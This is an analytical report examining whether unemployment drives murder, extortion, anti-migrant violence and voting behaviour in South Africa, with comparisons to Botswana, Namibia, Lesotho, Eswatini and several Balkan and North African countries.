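In the table, the 1994 murder rate comes from BusinessLIVE (2022) and the 2011/12 rate from the Institute for Security Studies' *Analysis of murder in SA's deadliest provinces calls for policing rethink*. The later rates come from the institute's *Debate about SA's falling murder levels masks a deeper crisis* and GroundUp's *SA murder rate edges down* (2026).

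| Year | Murders per 100,000 people | Official unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 64 | About 20% |
| 2011/12 | 29.5 | About 25% |
| 2022/23 | 45.2 | About 33% |
| 2025/26 | 36.6 | About 32% |

Between 1994 and 2011/12, South Africa's murder rate fell by more than half while unemployment rose. The end of local wars between political parties in KwaZulu-Natal and around Johannesburg explains some of the early fall, but the rate kept falling long afterwards. Murder and unemployment rates both rose in the decade after 2011/12. Since 2022/23, the murder rate has dropped by about a fifth with hardly any change in unemployment. Something other than unemployment must drive most of these changes, although the murder rate might have been lower throughout if more people had had jobs.

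Researchers disagree about why murder has fallen recently, and the Institute for Security Studies summarised four explanations. The writer Jonny Steinberg suspects a fault in the data, because little else in the country has changed. Gareth Newham, an adviser to the police minister, credits better policing of the worst areas. Jean Redpath, a criminal justice researcher, points to the end of power cuts. The analyst James Myburgh thinks murder is returning to its level before the pandemic, helped by a decline in robbery as people carry less cash. None of the four credits an improvement in the job market.

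Researchers could test Steinberg's suspicion against mortuary records, because pathologists count bodies independently of the police. But the South African Medical Research Council's latest national count, *The 3rd Injury Mortality Survey*, covers 2020/21, before the fall began.

The fall in murders is also slowing, from 9.5% year on year in the first quarter of 2026 to 5.9% in the second and 3.5% in the third. In *Release of the second quarter crime statistics* (2026), the acting police minister, Firoz Cachalia, said there were more than 1,600 fewer murders in the third quarter, but the published counts differ by only 204.

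### Who dies, and where

South Africa's murder rate of 36.6 per 100,000 people compares with averages of about 12.7 for Africa and 5.6 for the world. Within the country, the Eastern Cape had 14.3 murders per 100,000 people in the first three months of 2026, the Western Cape 12.8 and Limpopo 2.9, according to The Citizen's *Crime stats*. The Eastern Cape and the Western Cape have the highest murder rates of any province, yet the unemployment rate in the Eastern Cape is more than twice that in the Western Cape.

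Westerdale (2026) reported in *Over 30% of SA's most murder-riddled police districts* that Cape Town had 83% of the Western Cape's murders. About 80% of South Africa's gang murders happen in that province.

Most victims are young men. *South Africa's male homicide epidemic hiding in plain sight* (Matzopoulos, Prinsloo and colleagues, 2023) used postmortem records to estimate that 19,477 people died by homicide in 2017, 87% of them male. The rate was 101.2 per 100,000 for males aged 15 to 29 and 12.1 for females of the same age. Nearly half of the male victims died on a Saturday or Sunday.

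Police attributed few of these deaths to robbery. Of the 5,181 murders in the first quarter of 2026, they attributed 898 to arguments, road rage and provocation, 299 to vigilantes and mobs, 251 to revenge, 242 to gangs and 235 to robbery. They gave no motive for most of the rest. The opportunity-cost account does little to explain killings that arise from arguments.

### Unemployment and violent crime

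Unemployed men are more likely than employed men to be murdered and to be suspected of murder. For *Who is killing South African men?* (Matzopoulos, Marineau and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked detectives about a sample of murders of men from 2017. Where the police had identified a main suspect, 63% of the victims had been killed by an acquaintance. There were 8.6 suspects in these killings per 100,000 among the unemployed and 4.1 among the employed.

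These rates do not adjust for age or neighbourhood. Young men are more likely both to be out of work and to get into fights. Shack settlements, where the murder rates were highest, have many unlit paths and unlicensed bars as well as many jobless residents. The police also had no suspect in nearly half of the cases they discussed.

*The Socio-Economic Determinants of Crime in South Africa* (Bhorat, Lilenstein and colleagues, 2017) compared police districts using crime records and census data from 2011. It found no relationship between unemployment and any type of crime, or between inequality and violent crime. Violent crime rose with a district's average income up to a point, then fell in the richest districts. An earlier study with 1996 data had linked employment to murder but to no other crime. Neither comparison can show which individuals committed crimes.

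Job losses that crime did not cause provide better evidence of whether unemployment raises crime. *Natural Resource Wealth and Crime* (Axbard, Benshaul-Tolonen and Poulsen, 2021) used world mineral prices, which can close a South African mine but hardly depend on crime nearby. It followed 1,084 police districts from 2003 to 2012 and compared each with its own past. When the value of a district's minerals fell by 10%, property crime rose by about 1.1%. If mining affects crime only through jobs, a 10% loss of local employment would raise property crime by about 18%.

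The estimated rise in violent crime was 0.4%, which could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.3% to a rise of 1.2%, so the effect could be as large as the one on property crime. The Community Work Programme's part-time public jobs weakened the effect of mineral prices on crime by 3.5% to 10%.

Some studies suggest that large economic shocks increase violence. Marais, Ndaguba and colleagues found in *Mine closure, social disruption, and crime in South Africa* that small cities where mining was declining had some of the highest crime rates, especially for sexual offences. Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea found in *Economic Shocks and Crime* (2017) that the Brazilian regions hit hardest by tariff cuts in the 1990s had a temporary rise in crime. The cuts also affected public services and inequality, so lost jobs may not explain the whole rise. The effects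 of a temporary shock are also a poor guide to what happens in places where unemployment has been very high for decades.

Countries can have mass unemployment without a high murder rate. Spain had fewer than one murder per 100,000 people in 2013, when its unemployment rate reached 26%. North Macedonia had unemployment above 30% for years and also had few murders. Jamaica's unemployment rate was below 5% in 2023, but its murder rate was close to 50 per 100,000.

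### Alcohol, guns and detectives

In July 2020 the South African government banned alcohol sales overnight. *Alcohol, Violence and Injury-Induced Mortality* (Barron, Parry and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the ban cut deaths from injuries by at least 14%. Violent crime also dropped sharply. A night curfew that began at the same time may have contributed. Either way, violence fell within days while mass unemployment continued.

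Official crime figures probably understate the role of alcohol in murders. Xinhua's *South Africa sees decline in murders, violent crimes, but challenges remain* (2026) reported that police classed only 271 murders in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of the total, as alcohol-related. In the 2017 study, detectives said half of the suspects who had killed an acquaintance had been drinking.

Killers used guns in 2,552 murders in the same quarter, or 46%, compared with about a third in the 2017 mortuary records. Some of the guns came from police stores. In 2016 a former police colonel, Christiaan Prinsloo, went to prison for selling about 2,000 of these firearms, many of which reached Cape Town's gangs. Guns probably make gang disputes and robberies deadlier, but they explain less of the murder rate in provinces where most killers use knives.

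The share of murders that police solve also fell, from roughly three in ten in 2011/12 to about one in eight by 2022/23, while the murder rate was rising. Killers who expect to go free may be more willing to kill again, and witnesses may stay silent if they expect to meet the killer in the street. A rise in murders could also lower the share solved, because detectives have less time for each case.

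The evidence that inequality causes violent crime is stronger internationally than within South Africa. Bhorat and colleagues cite a review of 34 studies, nearly all of which linked poverty and inequality to violent crime. Their own result may differ because their figures measure inequality only within each police district, and a township and the rich suburb beside it may be in different districts.

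In South Africa, the evidence of a direct effect on violence is strongest for alcohol. Unemployment clearly affects theft, and it may leave more young men idle in dangerous places, but no South African study has shown that it is the main cause of murder.

### A constitution without safety

South Africa negotiated its democratic constitution when the murder rate was near its peak, and the constitution has survived even though the rate has remained very high. Jamaica has also held competitive elections since independence in 1962 despite severe violence. A man who kills an acquaintance does not usually challenge the authority of parliament or the courts, so thousands of such murders need not threaten the constitutional order.

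The danger is that frightened voters will accept the loss of basic rights and constitutional limits. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele suspended basic rights in 2022 and jailed tens of thousands of alleged gang members. Murders fell steeply, and in 2024 voters gave him a second consecutive term, which the constitution had long been understood to forbid.

More than half of South Africans say they would prefer military rule to the present democracy, according to Grootes's *Why is our murder rate declining so quickly?* (2026). Grootes thinks fear of violent crime is a major reason, and notes that this fear helps parties that promise to use force against criminals. Corruption and unemployment could also lead people to give this answer, and giving it to an interviewer is very different from supporting a coup.

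### Extortion and the contest for contracts

Since about 2015, groups that call themselves business forums have been stopping work on South African building sites. Newspapers call them the "construction mafia". Typically, a group of men, some of them armed, arrives at a site, orders the workers to leave and demands 30% of the contract's value. They may accept subcontracts, jobs or cash instead.

The 30% comes from procurement rules that took effect in 2017. For state contracts above R30 million, public bodies had to make the winning firm subcontract at least 30% of the work to small businesses owned by disadvantaged groups, where feasible. The rules did not entitle anyone to turn up and claim the money. The government removed the requirement in 2023, but the demands continued.

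South African contractors often pay groups that shut down their building sites, because waiting for the police costs more. If a stoppage costs a firm R400,000 a day and the police take two weeks to clear the site, the firm loses R5.6 million, so it saves money by paying the group R3 million. Other groups then learn that the method works. In 2019 the construction industry said that such groups had disrupted at least 183 projects worth more than R63 billion.

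Unemployment makes it easier for a business forum to gather a crowd, because the forum can promise unemployed residents work on the site. But the leaders often have their own businesses or political contacts. Mass unemployment had also lasted two decades by the time the extortion spread, so the 30% rule and weak policing explain the timing better. Extortion also destroys jobs when builders abandon a project or decide not to bid.

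Extortion has spread well beyond construction. Gangs in Cape Town's townships charge shopkeepers, many of them Somali, for "protection". Minibus taxi associations, whose members carry most of the country's commuters, have long used gunmen to fight over routes. In May 2026 police described extortion as deeply entrenched in several provinces (Molefe, *Violent crime drops 4.6% as SAPS battles gangs, extortion and organised crime*).

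Some people kill for public office and the contracts that come with it. A councillor has a salary and some influence over who gets municipal work, in towns where few other jobs pay as well. In 2018 an inquiry led by the lawyer Marumo Moerane linked many political killings in KwaZulu-Natal to competition for posts and tenders. Mashishi (2026) reported in *Murder drops 5.9%, but political killings spike ahead of local government elections* that such killings rose again before the 2026 local elections. They count as political violence, although the killers usually want a share of the state's money, not to overthrow the state.

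### Attacks on migrants

In May 2008, crowds in Alexandra, Johannesburg, began attacking people they took to be foreigners. The violence spread to several provinces, killed 62 people, 21 of them South Africans, and drove more than 100,000 from their homes.

Another wave began around Durban in 2015, a few weeks after the Zulu king, Goodwill Zwelithini, said that foreigners should go home. He later said that the media had distorted his words. At least seven people died in the violence. In September 2019, crowds looted foreign-owned shops in Johannesburg and Pretoria, and at least 12 people died, most of them South Africans.

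Since then, organised movements have campaigned against foreigners. Operation Dudula, whose name comes from a Zulu word for forcing something out, started in Soweto in 2021. Its members marched through trading areas, demanded that employers dismiss foreigners and later registered the movement as a political party. In 2025 they stood outside public clinics and turned away patients who could not show South African identity documents. That November, the High Court in Johannesburg ordered them to stop demanding people's identity documents and blocking access to clinics and schools.

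March and March began in Durban in 2025 under Jacinta Ngobese-Zuma, a former radio presenter. It also picketed clinics, and it called the nationwide demonstrations of June 2026. The leaders of both movements say they oppose illegal immigration and deny promoting violence. Their campaigns have mostly been less deadly than the attacks of 2008, but they put pressure on migrants all year and in many towns at once.

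### Is it about jobs?

In national surveys by the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African state research body, people asked to explain attacks on foreigners often said that foreigners took jobs or committed crimes. More than one in ten adults said they had never taken part in violence against foreigners but would be prepared to.

The number of migrants is too small to explain mass unemployment, however. The 2022 census counted about 2.4 million people born abroad. Suppose that all of them had jobs, that all of them left, and that unemployed South Africans took every one of those jobs. Unemployment would fall from 8.6 million to 6.2 million, and the official rate would be

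6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 16.8) = 27%

The census probably missed many undocumented migrants, but their departure would end unemployment only if the census had missed more than six million workers. The calculation also leaves out the jobs that migrants create. A 2018 World Bank study estimated that each immigrant worker created about two jobs for South Africans between 1996 and 2011.

Individual shopkeepers can still face real competition. Vanya Gastrow, who studied Somali traders around Cape Town, described how South African shop owners in Khayelitsha, a large township, sent letters in 2009 ordering foreign shopkeepers to close. Later talks produced an agreement to limit new foreign-owned shops. Business owners, not the unemployed, therefore had the clearest economic motive.

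After the 2008 attacks, Jean Pierre Misago and colleagues at the University of the Witwatersrand compared places that had violence with similar places that did not. Unemployment and large migrant populations were common in both. Local leaders, or people who wanted to become leaders, had usually organised the attacks to gain authority or remove business rivals. This supports the mobilisation account. Joblessness gives these organisers a ready audience, especially since people can confront a foreign neighbour more easily than they can address a shortage of jobs.

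### Private protection

South Africa has about 600,000 working private security guards and about 180,000 police employees, some of whom are civilians. Guarding provides roughly one in 28 jobs, so many people who might otherwise be unemployed have work because others fear crime. Many guards earn little and live in townships that no security company patrols.

Households in the richer suburbs pay for alarms linked to armed patrols, and some neighbourhoods have gated their streets and installed cameras. Other households live in walled estates with electric fences and guards who check every visitor. The largest estates have their own schools, offices and shops, so residents can spend most of the day inside.

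Townships and shack settlements have often had fewer police officers per resident than safer, richer areas. In 2018 the Equality Court in Cape Town found that the way the police allocated staff in the Western Cape discriminated unfairly against Black and poor people. Without reliable police or the money for guards, some residents punish suspects themselves. Vigilantes and mobs committed 299 murders in the first quarter of 2026, more than robbers did.

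Critics argue that private security makes the better-off willing to tolerate disorder. Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", when dissatisfied people leave a service, and "voice", when they stay and complain. If the residents with the most money and influence buy their own protection, the police lose their most effective critics. The wealthy then have less reason to demand reform, which might leave poor areas dangerous. They also have less reason to support a strongman who promises safety, which might help the constitution survive.

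Some of the evidence fits this argument. Bhorat and colleagues found that property crime rose with a district's income but fell again in the richest districts, as one would expect if expensive protection works. They found no such pattern for robbery, perhaps because robbers can wait for people to leave their homes. The court's finding on police staffing also suggests that poor residents have had little success getting officers moved to where the murders happen.

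But private security does not seem to have made the better-off indifferent to public safety. Government spending on crime prevention tripled after the mid-1990s, according to Axbard and colleagues, while the security industry was expanding. If the better-off had stopped caring, that spending should have stagnated. Business groups still press the government about crime, and many professionals who can afford guards emigrate, often naming crime as a reason. Private security seems to have weakened the pressure for better policing in townships more than the pressure for policing in general. A proper test would follow families before and after they moved into estates to see whether they became less interested in public safety.

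Guards also cannot replace the state in a large emergency. In July 2021 they could not hold back the crowds at many malls and warehouses, and business owners, like everyone else, had to wait for soldiers.

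## Elections in South Africa and its neighbours

The ANC won an outright majority in every South African national election from 1994 to 2019, although about a fifth or more of the labour force was unemployed throughout. It lost that majority in May 2024 and agreed to share power. Botswana, Namibia and Lesotho also have high unemployment and competitive elections. Eswatini has high unemployment too, but its king appoints the government.

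### The ANC's decline from 1994 to 2024

Turnout in the table is the number of voters as a share of all eligible adults, registered or not. The political scientist Collette Schulz-Herzenberg told Daily Maverick that a growing number of adults never register, so turnout among registered voters overstates the share of adults who vote. The last column is the ANC's share of the vote multiplied by turnout.

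| Year | ANC share of the vote | Turnout of eligible adults | Eligible adults who voted ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 62.7% | 86% | 54% |
| 1999 | 66.4% | 72% | 48% |
| 2004 | 69.7% | 58% | 40% |
| 2009 | 65.9% | 60% | 40% |
| 2014 | 62.1% | 57% | 35% |
| 2019 | 57.5% | 49% | 28% |
| 2024 | 40.2% | 41% | 16% |

More than half of all eligible adults voted for the ANC in 1994, and about one in six did in 2024. Most of that decline happened while the party was still winning elections easily.

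The ANC's share of the vote rose along with unemployment between 1994 and 2004, then slipped in 2009 after several years of falling unemployment.

The ANC's share of the vote fell by 17 percentage points between the 2019 and 2024 elections. The uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party, which former president Jacob Zuma had launched less than six months before the 2024 election, won 14.6%. According to Runciman and Pare, in *South African voters shifted support in 2024*, 69% of MK's votes came from KwaZulu-Natal, Zuma's home province, and many of these voters had probably supported the ANC before. The Democratic Alliance (DA), a pro-business party with most of the white vote, won 21.8%, about the same as in 2019. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical left-wing party, fell to 9.5%.

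The Constitutional Court had barred Zuma from standing for parliament because of his contempt sentence, so many people feared a repeat of the July 2021 riots. MK called the result rigged and went to court but later withdrew the case, and no large riots followed. The ANC accepted its defeat, although pessimistic academics had predicted for thirty years that it would not, according to *The Long Decline of South Africa's ANC* (2024).

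The ANC then formed a coalition with the DA and eight smaller parties, allAfrica reported. The change of government was orderly but only partial, because the ANC kept the presidency. A year later, long power cuts had stopped but unemployment was still 32.9%, according to the University of Reading.

### The local elections of November 2026

South Africans elected new municipal councils on 4 November 2026. The 2026 figures in the table are the Electoral Commission's final ones, from allAfrica's *Electoral Commission Declares Local Govt Elections 2026 Free and Fair* (2026).

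| Party | Vote in 2021 | Vote in 2026 | Councils with an outright majority in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 45.6% | 30.8% | 53 |
| DA | 21.6% | 24.6% | 12 |
| MK | Did not exist | 9.8% | 3 |
| EFF | 10.3% | 6.2% | 0 |
| ActionSA | 2.3% | 5.7% | 0 |

The ANC controlled 122 of the country's 213 councils after the 2021 elections. Steyn (2026), in *Turnout Up, ANC Down, and a Wave of Coalitions*, put its new total at 54, one more than the Commission did, and counted 138 councils that would need coalitions, almost double the number in 2021. The Commission announced that 127 councils had no majority and 72 did, but those figures add up to 199, not 213. Its list of winners implies that 139 councils had no majority.

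The ANC is still the largest party in 128 councils, most of them outside the big cities. It lost seats in all eight metros, the municipalities that cover the largest urban areas. The DA won the most votes in five metros, the ANC in two and MK in one, according to Westerdale (2026), in *Here are the final 2026 local government election results*. MK came first in eThekwini, which includes Durban, winning 86 of 223 seats to the ANC's 37. Nationally, though, MK's share was a third lower than in 2024.

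Two parties that want much tougher action against illegal immigration also gained. ActionSA, founded by a former mayor of Johannesburg, more than doubled its share of the vote and won extra seats in every metro. The Patriotic Alliance, whose slogan means "they must go", grew in the Western Cape. The EFF, which has argued for open borders within Africa, lost ground in every metro. These results fit the year's marches against migrants, but they are weak evidence that migration decided many votes, because ActionSA also campaigned on crime and broken services, and the EFF had already been losing supporters to MK.

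Turnout in South Africa's municipal elections rose from 45.9% of registered voters in 2021 to 52%. As a share of all adults, it rose from about 30% to 34%. The 70% of adults who did not vote in 2021 were split evenly between those who had registered and those who had not, according to GroundUp's *Only 1 in 3 people vote for their municipality* (2026).

The extra voters may not have been poor. Tessa Dooms, director of a research organisation called the Rivonia Circle, thought the increase had come mainly from the middle class. She told Mabasa (2026), in *Over 15.9 million South Africans vote as service delivery woes fuel turnout*, that water and electricity failures were now reaching suburbs whose residents had previously paid for private alternatives. She spoke before the final count, which was a million votes lower than the total in the article's title.

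### How unemployed people vote

Before the 2024 election, 71% of South Africans named unemployment as one of the three problems the government should deal with first, according to Afrobarometer's *Unemployment, unreliable electricity supply, and corruption are South Africans’ top concerns* (2024). Electricity came next with 26%, and 21% named corruption. One might therefore expect people without jobs to be especially keen to remove the ANC.

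They do not seem to have been. In *Factors determining voter choice in South Africa's 2024 national general elections*, Patel, Sadie and de Klerk (2024) used logistic regression to compare people who chose the ANC with those who chose an opposition party in the 2023 survey of 3,511 people. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for choosing the ANC |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0.98 |
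| One point more trust in the president, parliament and the ANC government, on a five-point scale | 2.4 |
| Chose a party because it is not corrupt or will fight corruption | 0.62 |
| One age group older | 1.5 |
| Rural rather than urban | 1.3 |

The margin of error for the unemployed runs from 0.70 to 1.36, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The regression also left out more than half of the sample, often because people would not state their income.

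A bigger problem is that the regression compares unemployed people with everyone else. If a worker who supports two jobless brothers is as angry about unemployment as they are, all three may stop voting for the ANC, and the estimated effect of being unemployed would still be zero. The regression also holds trust in the government constant. If people vote against the government because losing a job made them trust it less, the effect would appear under trust instead of unemployment.

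Patel and colleagues also excluded people who did not plan to vote, which matters because many unhappy ANC voters stay at home. Runciman and Pare surveyed 3,905 registered voters in five metros just after the 2021 local elections. Among Black Africans who had previously voted for the ANC, 27% had abstained and 8% had switched to an opposition party.

Most people who gave reasons for abstaining described practical obstacles, such as being at work or away from the ward where they were registered. Disappointment with services was the third most common kind of explanation, and unemployed, poor and Black African respondents mentioned it more often than others, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Analysing voter abstention in the 2021 local government elections*. Only 14% of those eligible to vote in the last three elections had missed all three. This suggests that most abstainers have not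 given up on politics for good, although the survey did not cover people who had never registered.

Young people have the highest unemployment and the lowest turnout. Only 35% of registered voters in their twenties voted in 2021. In allAfrica's *Young South Africans Aren't Apathetic* (2026), Thandi Van Heyningen of the Institute for Security Studies described interviews with 41 township residents, most aged 18 to 35. She concluded that the young people were alienated from a system they thought did nothing for them. Young people interviewed in *Young people don't vote* (Mashishi, 2026) wanted parties to drop their slogans, deal with young people's problems and put forward younger candidates.

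Age could account for much of this, since young people vote less than older people in most democracies, including those with plenty of jobs. Afrobarometer also found that people who planned to vote in 2024 had much the same priorities as those who did not. Unemployment probably keeps some people from voting, but these surveys do not measure how many.

### Whether voters punished the ANC for unemployment

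Jobs were the most common reason for choosing a party in the 2023 survey, but the reasons voters gave at the 2026 local elections were more evenly spread. In HSRC's *2026 Local Government Elections* (2026), a survey of 13,198 people at polling stations, 39% said the wish for reliable services had a big influence on their decision to vote, 38% said the same of improving the economy and 36% of fighting corruption. The survey did not list jobs as a separate option, and councils can do little about them.

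The provincial results suggest that unemployment was not the main reason for the ANC's defeat in 2024. If it had been, the Eastern Cape should have been among the party's worst provinces, because it had some of the country's highest unemployment. The ANC still won more than 60% of the vote there. In KwaZulu-Natal, where unemployment was lower, its share fell from more than half to less than a fifth. But provincial totals cannot show how unemployed people voted.

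Concern about corruption is more clearly linked to party choice, but people often choose a party first and find reasons afterwards. Someone who has voted for the DA for years is likely to say it is less corrupt than the ANC. The finding that people who cared about corruption tended to reject the ANC may therefore partly reflect older loyalties.

The evidence on whether services affect votes is also mixed. *Do voters reward good services in Southern Africa* (2022) found that better services were not associated with a higher vote for the ruling party in any of its four cases. Even if voters don't reward a party for improving services, they could still punish it when services collapse, as South Africa's electricity supply did in 2022 and 2023.

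The split in the ANC explains the size of its losses in 2024 better than anger about jobs, corruption or power cuts. Unemployment had for decades given voters a reason to leave the party, but Zuma gave many ANC voters in KwaZulu-Natal a new party to vote for. Their anger probably made them more willing to follow him.

### How the ANC kept its majority for 30 years

For many Black South Africans, the ANC was the party that had ended apartheid. In the survey by Patel and colleagues, people who chose a party because it "brought freedom and democracy" had 58% higher odds of choosing the ANC. The party had also brought electricity, water, houses and social grants to millions of people, which left many families better off than in 1994 even if nobody in them had a job. Until 2020, some grant recipients also feared losing their grants under another party.

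The DA, the largest opposition party, had trouble winning over these voters. Runciman and Pare found that 76% of Black Africans in their sample had voted for the ANC at least once between 2016 and 2021, while 93% of white respondents had voted for the DA. Earlier breakaways from the ANC, including the EFF, did not take enough votes to end its majority.

Abstention also helped the ANC, because seats depend on the votes people cast. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters support the ruling party and 15 of them become fed up with it. If all 15 stay at home, the party's share is

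45 ÷ 85 = 53%

and it keeps its majority. If all 15 switch to other parties, its share is

45 ÷ 100 = 45%

and it loses. For years, most disappointed ANC voters did the first of these. Many also protested about services between elections, which could get a councillor removed without bringing an opposition party to power.

### Four neighbours with high unemployment

The unemployment rates in this table come from national surveys and censuses with different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

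| Country | Official unemployment rate | Main cash grants | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 27.6% (early 2024) | Pension from age 65, aid for the destitute | A former opposition alliance, since 2024 |
| Namibia | 36.9% (2023) | Pension from age 60, disability and child grants | SWAPO, since independence in 1990 |
| Lesotho | About 30% (2025) | Pension from age 70, grants for poor families with children | A coalition, since 2022 |
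| Eswatini | 35.4% (2023) | Grant from age 60, disability grant | The king |

None of the four countries has a grant for unemployed adults on the scale of South Africa's SRD grant. Their unemployed people rely mostly on relatives, pensions and casual work, as South Africa's did before 2020. Many families also have somebody working in South Africa.

The Botswana Democratic Party had won every election since independence in 1966, but in October 2024 it fell from 38 seats in parliament to four. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before officials had finished counting, and Duma Boko, a human rights lawyer, succeeded him within days.

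High unemployment was one of the main issues, but it was not new. A slump in diamond sales had recently cut government income, and a former president, Ian Khama, had turned against his old party. The voting system also exaggerated the change. Each constituency elects only the candidate with the most votes, so the ruling party won less than 7% of the seats with about 30% of the vote.

Boko's government announced that it would raise the old-age pension from 830 to 1,400 pula a month, or roughly R1,800. But the economic problems that had helped to defeat the former ruling party continued. Diamond sales stayed weak, and in August 2025 Boko declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicine.

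Namibia's voters kept SWAPO, the movement that had fought for independence from South African rule, in power. Its share of the parliamentary vote fell from 80% in 2014 to 53% in 2024, but it held a narrow majority, and Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah became the country's first female president. Opposition parties challenged the presidential result because ballot papers ran out on election day and officials extended the voting. They accepted the Supreme Court's ruling against them in February 2025.

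*Regional Council Election Results*, published by the newspaper The Namibian, overstates the link between high unemployment and low turnout in regional elections in Khomas, Namibia's capital region, by calling it consistent. Windhoek East fits the pattern, with unemployment of only 6.6% and turnout of 33.0%, compared with around 25% in most constituencies. But the highest turnout, 33.6%, was in Katutura Central, part of the township where the apartheid authorities forced Black residents to live.

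Lesotho has changed its government much more often. Voters removed the governing coalition in 2015, 2017 and 2022. A prime minister also resigned in 2020 after police linked him to the murder of his estranged wife, which he denied. Sam Matekane, a diamond-mining businessman, won the 2022 election with a party he had founded about seven months earlier.

In July 2025 Matekane's government in Lesotho declared a two-year state of disaster over youth unemployment, which was close to 50%. American tariffs were threatening the garment factories that employ many of the country's workers, and the United States had cut its aid. A few weeks earlier, police had arrested an activist who had asked in an online video what had happened to the jobs Matekane promised. The next election is due in 2027.

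In Eswatini, King Mswati III appoints the prime minister and can dissolve parliament. Voters elect most members of the lower house, but candidates must stand as individuals, not for a party. Protests began in May 2021 after the death of a law student, which many blamed on the police. Young people then delivered petitions to their members of parliament, asking among other things for the right to elect the prime minister. In late June the government banned the petitions, and crowds burned and looted businesses, including some connected to the king.

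Soldiers and police fired on the crowds. Eswatini's human rights commission counted at least 46 deaths, and activists counted more. The country has about 1.2 million people, so even the lower figure is, per person, more than six times South Africa's death toll from the July 2021 riots. The king promised a national dialogue but kept his powers. In 2024 a court sentenced two former members of parliament who had called for democratic reform to 25 and 18 years in prison.

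### Do competitive elections absorb anger?

An election gives people who are angry about unemployment a lawful way to remove the government, so they may see less reason to riot. If this is right, opponents of a ruling party should view democracy more favourably after the party loses, and countries where rulers can lose elections should have less political violence.

For *Was South Africa's 2024 election a win for democracy*, Afrobarometer telephoned the same people before and after the vote. The share satisfied with the way democracy works rose from 36% to 59%, and the share who preferred democracy to any other system rose from 45% to 55%. Satisfaction grew most among people who did not support the ANC. The new coalition government had not yet had time to create any jobs, so the election result, or hope about what the coalition would do, was probably enough to change people's minds.

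That improvement may have been brief. Moepya, the Electoral Commission's chairperson, said in *Official Declaration of 2026 Local Government Elections Results* that before the elections, researchers had found low trust in parties, parliament, the courts and the Commission itself. People who are pleased with an election can still riot later over something else.

The evidence that competitive elections prevent violence is weaker. Of the four neighbours, Eswatini is the only one where parties cannot compete, and it had the deadliest recent unrest. Protesters there demanded the right to choose their government. But competitive elections did not prevent the July 2021 riots in South Africa. In Lesotho, soldiers attacked police stations in 2014 and the prime minister fled the country, two years after a peaceful change of government.

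Elections can also cause unrest if the losers think the count was dishonest. In Mozambique, another of South Africa's neighbours, more than 300 people died in the protests and police response that followed the disputed election of October 2024.

Four countries are too few to show whether elections made the difference. If exactly one of them was going to have a deadly crackdown for reasons unrelated to elections, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be Eswatini. The four also have a smaller combined population than South Africa's Gauteng province, and they differ in their armies, police and economies as well as in how they choose their leaders. Botswana and Namibia each stayed peaceful for decades while a single party won every national election. The chance to vote a government out may matter even when voters don't use it, or peace in these two countries may have had little to do with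 elections.

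## Bosnia, North Macedonia, Spain, Tunisia and Algeria compared

The unemployment rate is a poor predictor of which governments fall. Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Spain have all had periods of unemployment above 25% since the mid-1990s, yet they kept their constitutions and continued to hold elections. Protesters drove out the presidents of Tunisia in 2011, when unemployment was only about 13%, and Algeria in 2019, when it was about 11%.

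### The five records

Most of the rates in the table come from national labour force surveys. The Bosnian figure for 1995, the last year of the war, is a rough International Monetary Fund figure reproduced in CEIC's *Bosnia and Herzegovina Forecast*, which also gives Algeria's rate for 2019. The latest rates for Bosnia, North Macedonia, Spain and Tunisia come, in that order, from the Bosnian employment agency's *Monthly report*, Press24's *Стапката на невработеност падна на 11,2 отсто* (2026), Qué!'s *La EPA del tercer trimestre eleva el paro al 10,18%* (2026) and Selmi (2026), in *Chômage en Tunisie*. The Macedonian youth rate is from CEIC's *North Macedonia Labour Force Survey*. The Bosnian youth rate is less certain, because the data page *Bosnia and Herzegovina* gives no source for it.

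| | Bosnia | North Macedonia | Spain | Tunisia | Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment since about 1990 | 70% in 1995, 31% in 2006 | Average of 26% from 1993 to 2025 | 24% in 1994, 8% in 2007, 27% in early 2013 | About 16% in the 1990s, 19% in late 2011 | About 20% in 1990, nearly 30% in 2000, 10% in 2010 |
| Latest rate | 11.4% (early 2026) | 11.2% (late 2026) | 10.2% (late 2026) | 15.0% (late 2026) | 11.4% (2019) |
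| Youth rate | 28.2% (2025) | 32.3% (late 2024) | 23.3% (late 2026) | 37.2% (late 2026) | About 27% (2019) |
| Emigration | Very high | Very high | Low, though many immigrants left after 2008 | Moderate, partly by boat without visas | Moderate, partly by boat without visas |
| Income support | Remittances and veterans' payments; few get unemployment benefit | Remittances and aid for poor families | Up to two years of benefit, then a means-tested allowance | Food subsidies and aid for poor families | Food, fuel and housing subsidies; an allowance for young job-seekers since 2022 |
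| Informal work | Common | About 15% of workers | Less common | Nearly half of workers | About 40% of workers |
| Political outcome | Riots in 2014; the main ethnic parties stayed in power | Brief insurgency in 2001; several elected changes of government | New parties; orderly changes of government | Revolution in 2011; democracy until 2021 | Civil war in the 1990s; president forced out in 2019 |

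Recent unemployment rates in Bosnia and North Macedonia are much lower than South Africa's 33.7%, but the share of people with work is not much higher. In 2025, 43.5% of Bosnians aged 15 and over had a job, according to the country's statistics agency, BHAS, and Press24 put the Macedonian share at 46.5%. In South Africa, about four in ten people have a job. These shares aren't fully comparable, because the Balkan ones include pensioners and the South African one stops at age 64. Still, the Balkan unemployment rates leave out many people who have no work.

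### Relatives abroad, undeclared work and party jobs

In October 2025 only 15,210 people in Bosnia received unemployment benefit, or 4.82% of those registered as unemployed, according to N1's *Unemployment in Bosnia sees marginal decline as jobless rate drops to 11.2%*. More than 61% of those registered used their registration to get health insurance, which gives people a reason to register even if they have undeclared work. Federalna's *Porast broja nezaposlenih u BiH* (2026) reported that 309,531 people were registered with the employment offices in July 2026, but the labour force survey had found only 159,000 unemployed earlier that year. Many of the others probably had undeclared work or had stopped looking for a job.

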